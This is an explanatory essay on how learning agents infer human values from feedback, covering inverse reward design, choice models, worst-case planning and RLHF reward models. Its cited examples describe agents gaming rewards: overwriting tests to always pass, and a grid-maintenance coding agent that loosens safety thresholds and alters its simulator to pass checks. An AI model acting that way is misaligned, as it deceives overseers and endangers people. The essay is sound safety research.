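# What different kinds of feedback tell a learning agent about human values

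## Feedback as evidence about what people want

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a reward function gives each trajectory a score. Training changes the policy until its trajectories score well.

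People have to convey what they want from the agent through the reward function, and they are not good at writing reward functions. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum earns a point whenever it cleans up dirt, and the highest-scoring policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without ever finishing the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, describes a reward for writing code that passes its tests, which an agent can earn by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true".

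A designer can patch rules like these once somebody has noticed the trick. Driving is harder to write rules for. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng use it as an example of a task where it may be difficult to write down exactly how the different aims trade off against one another. Competent drivers weigh speed against comfort and safety all the time, but few of them could say how much weight they give each.

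An alternative is to leave the right reward function unknown and have the agent work it out from people. The true reward function scores outcomes as the person concerned would want them scored, but the agent never observes it. Instead, the agent observes several kinds of feedback: comparisons between two answers, corrections, judgements, measured results, and even a proxy reward, which is a reward function that a designer wrote down and that may be wrong. These are not equally good evidence. The agent also influences some of the feedback itself when it chooses what to show a person or learns from text it wrote, and it is not obvious how much, if at all, such feedback reflects what the person wants.

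### Two readings of a reward signal

Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as something to maximise, not as evidence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the "reward hypothesis" among the field's dogmas. This hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising a reward signal. A forum user, paul_dfr, calls this sort of view the constitutive interpretation, in which the signal itself is what the agent optimises for. In the rival evidential interpretation, the signal is an observation that helps the agent learn about something else, which is what matters.

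The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues for the evidential reading by way of natural agents, mice and people among them. His starting point is temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm that also fits some of what neuroscientists observe in the brain. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward that lies ahead from each state s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error

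δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

and adds that error to V(s). A mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, for which r = 1. If the mouse expected nothing beforehand, δ is 1, and from then on the sound predicts value.

In the standard theory, the reward r both corrects the estimate and is the quantity being estimated. De Font-Reaulx doubts that any one thing in an animal could do both. Innate signals, such as those triggered by food or injury, are simple enough to correct the estimate. But if they were also its target, science and love would be mere means to more of them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them. People generally regard such behaviour, known as wireheading, as pathological. Acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, are a more plausible target, but then we have to explain how the animal acquired them, and if it learned them, that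 learning already needed a target.

His solution is to separate the two jobs. The mind estimates and pursues a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and reward signals are observations of it. He compares this with sight, where the signal from the retina updates an estimate of an object's distance, not an estimate of anything about the retina. Information can then change a valuation without any reward signal, as when someone who wants a doughnut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. Wireheading also becomes pointless, because a signal that the agent manufactured is misleading evidence, and an agent that knows the source can disregard it.

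The textbook setup is the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate. Temporal-difference learning still converges on the correct values if the signal is only right on average, at least in the simple setting where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state. It does not if the signal errs systematically. In de Font-Reaulx's example, what matters for the agent is healthy eating but its signal is sugar, so more data does not help.

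The word "evidence" is the weak point here, because it suggests that there is something to find out. Suppose a woman eats ant larvae for the first time and likes them, then feels disgust when she learns what they are. She reflects that people have a built-in aversion to insects in the mouth, and discounts the disgust. On the evidential reading, she has treated her reactions like any other data, giving the disgust less weight as a sign of what she values because a known cause explains it. A critic will answer that she learned something about ant larvae but nothing about her values, and that people who drop their teenage ideals have changed rather than discovered what they wanted all along. A worse difficulty is that two observers could agree on every reaction she ever had and still disagree about which ones were errors, and no further reaction would settle it.

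De Font-Reaulx does not claim to settle the question either. He defines basic value by its role in a mind, and imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. One can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness does not exist, and whether anything makes his estimates correct is a further question. The objection seems less damaging when the learner and the person are different parties. An assistant trying to find out whether a user wants short answers is asking about something outside itself, and on a given day there usually is an answer. The critic's point about change still holds. Last year's choices are evidence of last year's tastes, and if the assistant's answers have changed those tastes since, it is measuring preferences it helped to create.

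### How far one choice should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update, and it is easiest to use in its odds form. For two hypotheses S and L about a person's values, and a signal x,

P(S | x) / P(L | x) = [P(S) / P(L)] × [P(x | S) / P(x | L)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if S is true divided by its probability if L is true. A ratio of 1 does not change the belief, however striking the signal looks.

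To get a ratio out of a choice, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, under which a person picks option c from a choice set C with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, r is the true reward, and β (the rationality coefficient) expresses how reliably the person's choices follow it. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the best option wins almost every time.

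Suppose an assistant shows a user a short answer and a long one. The user prefers either short answers (S) or long ones (L), and the preferred kind is worth 2 more to them than the other. The assistant initially considers S and L equally likely. The user picks the short answer with probability e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + 1) under S and 1 / (e^(2β) + 1) under L, so one short pick has a likelihood ratio of e^(2β) in favor of S.

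| Who picked the short answer | Probability if S | Probability if L | Likelihood ratio | Belief in S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| User, β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| User, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The assistant itself | same as under L | same as under S | 1 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the assistant made the selection. Whatever rule it used, it could rely only on what it already knew, so its pick was equally probable whichever kind of answer the user likes. The assistant therefore learns nothing about what the user likes from having made the pick. In the notation of causal inference, the pick is an intervention, do(a).

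Each independent pick multiplies the odds, so ten short picks in a row at β = 0.1 give as much evidence as one at β = 1, since (e^0.2)^10 = e^2. An agent can therefore learn from unreliable feedback, though more slowly, provided it has β about right. If it assumes β is 1 when the true value is 0.1, one short pick raises its probability that the user prefers short answers to 0.88, even though 45 percent of users who prefer long answers would have made the same pick.

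### The options behind a choice

A wrong assumption about the choice set C can mislead an agent as badly as a wrong β. If only the short answer loaded on the user's screen, the user "picks" it with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the choice is no evidence for either. An assistant that believes both answers were displayed will still update to 0.88. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

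An agent that is wrong about which options a person had can even infer the opposite of what they want. Suppose a user who likes long answers is offered a choice between 10 words and 50, and picks 50. If the agent thinks the options were 50 words and 500, it will take the choice as evidence that the user prefers short answers. With the numbers used above (β = 1, a difference of 2), the probability it assigns to the user liking long answers drops from 0.5 to 0.12.

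Freedman and colleagues tested how much such mistakes reduce a robot's performance. They built four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares with lava and a goal square. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one choice set, and a simulated robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. They then compared this robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every class of mistake, because the robot's belief about the reward usually didn't shift enough to change the best route. The losses were concentrated in one class, where the person's options didn't include the best route and each set contained routes that the other lacked. Losses in that class could be ten times the maximum in the two most similar classes.

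A fifth grid shows how an innocent assumption produces this. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests an ending, while the robot also counted a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route that touched lava, the robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free one. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors in the choice set cancel out on average if they are equally common in both directions and the person would have picked the same thing from either set. Real blind spots seem unlikely to be so balanced. The experiments used toy worlds with simulated people, so how often the severe cases arise in practice remains open.

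### Why choices alone do not fix the reward

One might hope that enough observations would sort all this out. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took up the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it, and met what they call degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that a reward function has to meet, for rewards that depend only on the state:

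Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every state s and action a.

In words, the action that the policy π takes must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. A reward function that is zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy. Among the reward functions that meet it, Ng and Russell proposed preferring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This preference is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the observed behaviour.

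People make mistakes, so an agent can't assume that their behaviour is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann show how much harder this makes it to infer what people want. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Even if it knows what the person would do in every situation, it cannot recover R, because for any reward function there is a planner that yields the observed policy (for example, one that ignores its input). A user who always picks the short answer may like short answers and choose well, like long answers and always choose wrongly, or have no preference and a habit of clicking on the shorter text.

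The Boltzmann model has the same gap. Its formula uses only the product of β and r, so a person with coefficient β and reward r makes every choice with the same probability as a person with −β and −r. The step to 0.88 in the worked example assumed that β was positive, which no number of picks could have confirmed.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not help identify their reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together. Flipping the sign of both adds almost nothing to this length, so a person's reasonable reward function and its exact opposite come out about equally simple. Empty explanations, such as one where the planner ignores its input, are close to the shortest of all. The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody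 has defined precisely, and the claim that the explanation we would endorse is a long one is a conjecture supported by qualitative reasons. The sign-flip argument needs much weaker assumptions and is a serious problem for the simplicity approach even without that conjecture.

Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and keeps repeating the cycle. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about pizza, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. Most people would quickly settle on one of these readings. Human judgements like this often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption.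 In their view it is too strong, because human errors are systematic and an agent using the model will mistake a repeated error for a preference. An agent's conclusions about a person's values therefore depend partly on its model of that person's errors.

Interpreting any stream of feedback requires knowing who produced the signal, which options they had, and what part the agent played in causing it. An error model for human choices applies only if a human made the choice, and the options determine what that person turned down. The agent's part is perhaps the easiest to miss, because a log can record a short answer the same way whether the user or the assistant picked it. At β = 1, the user's choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7.39, while the assistant's choice does not shift them.

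## A written reward function treated as evidence: inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward function is also choosing one from all the functions they could have written, usually after imagining or testing how the robot would behave with it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than the definition of it.

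"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths and grass lawns, keeping off the grass where it can. She writes a reward function that achieves this. After deployment the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, and a robot that takes her function literally may drive into it. Her function is good evidence of how she wants the robot to behave on dirt and grass, but it isn't evidence that she is indifferent to lava, because a function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the maps she had in mind.

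### The designer's choice as a likelihood

The reward functions here are weighted sums. A vector φ(ξ) counts the features of a trajectory ξ, such as its steps and its grass cells, and the reward is w·φ(ξ), where w holds one weight per feature. Let w be the weights Alice truly has in mind, v the weights she wrote down (the proxy reward), and M the training environment for which she wrote them. A robot that optimises v in M follows trajectories with certain average feature counts, φ_v, and those trajectories are worth w·φ_v to Alice. The observation model is

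P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ_v).

This is the Boltzmann choice model again, with reward functions as the options. Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under her true weights. β represents her skill as a designer.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One takes six steps, all on dirt, and the other takes four, three of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and the robot considers it equally likely that Alice's true penalty for a grass cell is 0 or 2. The dirt route is worth −6 to her in either case, while the grass route is worth −4 if the penalty is 0 and −10 if it is 2. She writes a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt. If half of the proxies she could have written lead to each route and β = 1, she would write one that leads to the dirt route with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.98 if she minds grass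 and 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 if she doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 8.2, so the robot's probability that she minds grass rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

The number Alice wrote next to "grass" affects this calculation only through the route it led to, so the robot treats all proxies that lead to the same route as the same evidence. Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight contributes nothing to w·φ_v whichever proxy she writes. The likelihood ratio between any two lava weights is therefore 1, and if the robot's prior beliefs about lava and grass are independent, its belief about lava does not change.

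### Computing the posterior

The proportionality sign in the observation model hides most of the work. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true weights after seeing the proxy is

P(w | v, M) ∝ [exp(β · w·φ_v) / Z(w)] · P(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β · w·φ_u) du,

where the integral runs over every proxy u that Alice could have written. The robot can't drop Z(w), because it differs from one candidate w to another. It measures how well proxies in general would have done by the standard of w. Without it, weights that make every trajectory look good would win by default.

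The grass example had only two kinds of proxy, so the integral reduced to two terms. Normally the proxies form a continuum, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ_u for each one. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and sums over the sample. They found that it helped to add the candidate w to the sample as well. The second replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

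Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimised Alice's proxy, then infers her weights as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better it thinks she is at designing rewards, the larger β is. In the grass example, the approximation is exact at β = 1. At β = 3 it gives a likelihood ratio of about 559, compared with 404 in the original model, so it exaggerates the evidence somewhat.

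### Planning with an uncertain lava penalty

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still drive into it. Suppose the proxy did not change the robot's prior, which gives a lava cell a weight of 0 with probability 3/4 and −10 with probability 1/4. The robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them through lava, or take an eight-step detour around it. Each step reduces the reward by 1, as before.

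| Planning rule | Lava weight it uses | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the proxy literally | 0 | −4 | −8 | crosses the lava |
| Use the mean of the posterior | −2.5 | −6.5 | −8 | crosses the lava |
| Assume the worst case | −10 | −14 | −8 | goes round |

The robot that plans with the mean behaves exactly like the one that did no inference. It would go round only if it gave the −10 penalty a probability above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximising the average function, so the spread of the distribution has no effect. They therefore had their robot plan for the worst case.

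In practice the robot can't check every reward function in its posterior, so it draws a sample of them and plans for the worst one in the sample. This means it can miss a rare danger. If the −10 penalty had a probability of 1 in 100 and the robot drew 100 reward functions, it would miss the penalty 37 percent of the time and cross.

The agent can also compute the worst case for a whole route or for each state separately. Suppose a second unknown terrain is as likely as lava to carry a penalty, independently of it. The whole-route version accounts for both penalties only if a single sample contains both, and the chance of this among ten samples is 48 percent. The state-by-state version can take each penalty from a different sample, so it accounts for both 89 percent of the time. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods, they found the state-by-state version substantially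 more robust, and they suspect this is the reason.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. Adding a constant to every option's features doesn't change what a robot that maximises expected reward will choose, but it can change which option looks best in the worst case. If a designer happens to encode one of two actions as all zeros, a cautious robot will choose it unless the other action is better under every sampled reward function. The team tried measuring reward relative to the starting state, to the average features in the training environment, and to the other trajectories available. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

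This assumes that the robot knows what the training environment contained. Suppose it wrongly believes that Alice wrote her function for the map in the table, lava included. Her proxy ignores lava and sends the robot across it, which a competent designer would be unlikely to write if lava were worth −10 to her. With β = 1 and the proxies again split evenly between the two routes, the likelihood ratio is 397 in favour of lava being harmless, and the robot's confidence that it is harmless rises from 75 percent to more than 99.9 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are. An omission is informative only if the speaker had reason to mention what was left out, so a robot that wrongly assumes Alice had lava in mind will treat her oversight as evidence that crossing it is acceptable.

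### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a family of grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The researchers compared robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with robots that optimised the proxy literally, measuring the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

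The robot could observe the terrain type directly in two simple versions. One is the case described so far, where lava is missing from training. The other models reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measure that no longer matches the goal. In this version, the robot has two sensors that each read terrain as grass, dirt or target. They always agree in training, so the robot's behaviour there depends only on the sum of the weights on the two "target" readings, and Alice's proxy gives no evidence about how to divide the weight between them. In the test maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A literal robot heads for the lava if its proxy relies on the first sensor. The cautious robot goes to a cell that both sensors read as the target.

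In the two harder versions, the robot observed each cell only as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The proxy gave +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had no value for lava. In one version, the designers used 1,000 examples of the three known terrains to fit a linear function from the 50 numbers to these rewards. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned each label its reward.

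Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. When the reward was a linear function of raw readings, the results largely matched those of the simple versions, even though the robot had no concept of lava. Reward functions that implicitly penalise lava's unusual readings would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior included some of them and the worst-case planner avoided the lava cells.

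Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier has to label every lava cell, so on a map with enough of them there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as the target. Using the classifier also makes the inference harder. The robot is searching for a reward that is linear in the 50 numbers, but the proxy's behaviour now depends on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The robot has to find a reward that reproduces the behaviour at all before it can work out how uncertain to be.

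These experiments are a fair test of whether the inference and planning work when the assumptions hold, but a weak test of the assumptions about designers, because no human designer took part. The researchers picked the proxy at random in the simple versions and set it themselves in the harder ones. They acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as independent and unsystematic, and they propose studies with people as a next step.

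Two more of the limits they list seem serious. The rewards are linear, and the robot has to solve planning problems as part of the inference, which is slow in complex environments. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no linear function of those values would come close to what Alice wants, and inference can't find a reward function that the prior excludes.

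### What caution costs

The worst-case planner avoids whatever it doesn't know, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. If the unknown cell in the example were instead worth +10 with probability 3/4 and −10 with probability 1/4, the short route would have an expected value of +1, against −8 for the detour. But its worst case would still be −14, so the robot would still take the detour.

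A softer rule is to maximise the average reward over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, a measure economists call conditional value at risk. At a level of 10 percent, the robot in the original lava example goes round the lava, because the −10 penalty applies in all of the worst 10 percent of cases. If the penalty had a probability of only 1 in 100, it would apply in only a tenth of those cases, the short route would score −5, and the robot would cross.

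Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared this rule with planning by the mean. Their posterior comes from demonstrations instead of a written reward, but the planning problem is the same. They used 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells with five short demonstrations each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. With a slow but accurate method of sampling the posterior, the cautious policy scored 75.8 on the true reward and the mean policy 75.4. With their own faster approximation, the cautious policy scored about four points lower than the mean policy (66.9 against 70.8). Caution improved the average over the worst tenth of cases by about two points with the first method and less than one with the second, which is within the margin of error. The best policy for the true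 reward scored −4.1 on that measure because it walked through states that the demonstrations had never covered. Caution therefore did little harm here but also brought little benefit, at least on average over random grids with no special catastrophe in them.

Worst-case planning doesn't strictly need a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the model of the designer and assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy across the situations that some trusted reference policy visits. The agent then maximises its reward under the worst function that fits this description. With the proxy scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this amounts to maximising

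r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²),

where E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the situations it visits differ from those the reference policy visits. At r = 1 the penalty vanishes and the agent maximises the proxy. As r falls towards 0, the agent stays closer and closer to the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than an earlier method of the same family in all five of their test environments. But the lava problem remains. The correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in situations the reference policy never visits, and their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations that the reference policy does visit. Someone also has to choose r, which can't be measured without knowing the true reward.

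### Getting more evidence from the designer

A robot that is unsure about lava could also ask its designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well, and two papers from 2018 looked for ways to get more information from the designer.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an assistant that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the flight she wants from the training set, a non-stop one for $7. She dislikes overnight flights and would pay $3 to avoid one, but she forgets to include this because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Plain inverse reward design infers that the $7 flight was the best available but learns nothing about overnight flights. The active version has Alice choose between two candidate reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight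 flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She would not want to book either flight, but her choice of the second function shows that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2.

This works because pairwise questions can in principle recover the whole ranking, while a person who picks one favourite from a large set reveals nothing about the order of the rest. The assistant selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew Alice's true reward. Without the subtraction, the assistant could favour questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice would choose almost at random, and those answers carry little information.

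Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight choices and on a navigation task, with 20 questions per run. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results in new environments than plain inverse reward design, and actively chosen ones did better still. On the first question, however, larger sets were better. In a side experiment, the assistant's prior wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, and the assistant became very sure of its conclusions and performed badly. All the answers came from simulated designers who followed the Boltzmann model with the same β that the assistant assumed, so the results are probably close to a best case. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Alice could reveal her view of overnight flights only because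 the training set included some, and the assistant could learn about lava only if a training map contained it.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, take another route to more evidence. Designers normally look for one reward function that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. If the proxies are independent given the true reward, their likelihoods multiply:

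P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N) × P(w).

The researchers tested this with 30 people in a grid world and 60 with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, participants took 51.4 percent less time with separate proxies than with a single joint function, and the robot's regret in new environments (the reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour) was 69.8 percent lower. Part of the gain might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting the task, so the researchers applied the same inference to the joint function, and separate proxies still did better. However, participants were shown the desired trajectory and asked to write a reward that produced it, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted, which is one of the hard parts of real reward design.

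The advantage was clearest when environments each contained three or four of the five terrain types, and mostly disappeared when they contained two or all five. A follow-up study found that environments where only a few reward functions produce the desired behaviour take designers longer but are more informative. This fits the observation model, because if almost any proxy would have led to the right route, the designer's choice of proxy is weak evidence about their values. The independence assumption is somewhat doubtful, since a designer with one blind spot will probably have it in all five environments, and the formula will count it as five separate pieces of evidence. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the mean of the posterior, so their robot would cross the lava in the earlier example.

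### When a capable agent optimises a fixed proxy

Lavaland robots are not very capable, and the worst they can do is destroy themselves. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a more capable agent. A designer gives it a fixed proxy reward that scores only outcomes, and the agent knows its environment well enough to find the policy that scores highest. They argue that such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward.

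They define a catastrophe as performance below some threshold V that lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward that a policy can get with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with a randomly initialised network, for example, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the true reward that a fully capable agent gets by optimising a reward function unrelated to the true one. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent will use all its abilities to rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score.

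Their main theorem says that a proxy whose optimisation stays above the threshold must carry at least

(1/p) · D(V ‖ ε)

bits of information about the true reward. Here ε is the second baseline plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε, and it grows as ε shrinks, which roughly means as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. It enters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so has to identify about 1/p safe ones before one of them is likely to be.

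Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Its reward rises, but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list.

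How worrying the theorem is depends on the size of the bound. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the designer only has to single out some safe outcome, which can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, and even if p is one in a million, the bound is only 290 kilobytes. For the bound to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be extraordinarily rare.

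The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, assuming that either all the outcomes in a cluster are achievable or none are. That assumption seems doubtful for broad clusters, because an agent could probably achieve some version of "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" in almost any environment. In that case, 1/p would be close to 1.

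If the theorem's assumptions hold, it still applies to a robot that treats the proxy as evidence. Once the robot has computed the mean of its posterior, that mean is also a fixed reward function, and it contains no information that the designer didn't supply. The proof starts with proxies of this kind, which equal the expected true reward given the proxy itself.

Limiting optimisation does help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy and some limit on optimisation let the agent do better than the uninformed baseline. The limit in their proof is a penalty for departing from the uninformed policies, similar in form to the one Liu and colleagues derive from worst-case planning. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable limit, and a tighter limit also reduces the good the agent can do.

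Their other suggestion is to update the objective while the agent works, instead of fixing it in advance. The designer could give feedback after watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, as in the flight example, but in the environment where it works. If the robot can stop in front of the lava and ask, Alice doesn't need to have thought of lava beforehand. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

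## Comparisons between two of the agent's outputs

In a comparison, a person looks at two of the agent's outputs and picks the better one. The feedback therefore concerns what the agent actually does, and it can continue for as long as the agent is learning. Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise bad behaviour that they failed to foresee. For example, Alice didn't think of lava when she wrote her reward function, but she would have objected at once to a video of the robot driving into it.

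Developers use the same method to turn language models, programs trained to continue a text, into assistants. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

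### From a choice to a reward model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices. A comparison is the simplest case, because the person sees the whole choice set. With two options, worth r₁ and r₂ to the person, the Boltzmann model gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(β · r₁) / [exp(β · r₁) + exp(β · r₂)].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · r₁) turns this into

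P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂))] = σ(β · (r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The earlier example of short and long answers already used the formula: with β = 1 and a difference of 2, σ(2) = 0.88.

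The reward model r̂ is a neural network that gives each output a score. The scale of the scores takes the place of β. Training minimises

loss(r̂) = −Σ log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the pair adds 2.13. The network with the lowest loss is the one under which the picks people made were most probable.

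The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a comparison can't show whether the better answer is good. With language models, people normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. If the reward model gives an answer about tax 5 points and an answer about cooking 3, the labels don't support that ordering. And if both answers to a request are harmful, choosing the less harmful one doesn't mean the person approves of it. They may have preferred a refusal, but they could express this only if one of the two answers was a refusal.

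A comparison also gives no evidence about anything the two options have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person chooses a path around the rug over a path across it, and both paths end at the goal. The choice shows that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but it is equally likely whether the person wants the robot to reach the goal or doesn't care about the goal. Similarly, if two answers contain the same factual error, a person's choice between them gives no evidence about how much they mind the error.

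Both limits concern the particular pairs that people see. If people followed the Boltzmann model with a known positive β, and the agent knew the choice probabilities for every possible pair of trajectories, it could work out the true reward of each trajectory up to a single additive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In practice, people see only a tiny fraction of the pairs. The agent produces both trajectories in each pair, and the person adds only a label, which carries at most one bit of information.

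### The 2017 experiments

The method's present form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier systems had learned from human rankings, but mostly on small problems or with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks on tasks that need thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could watch.

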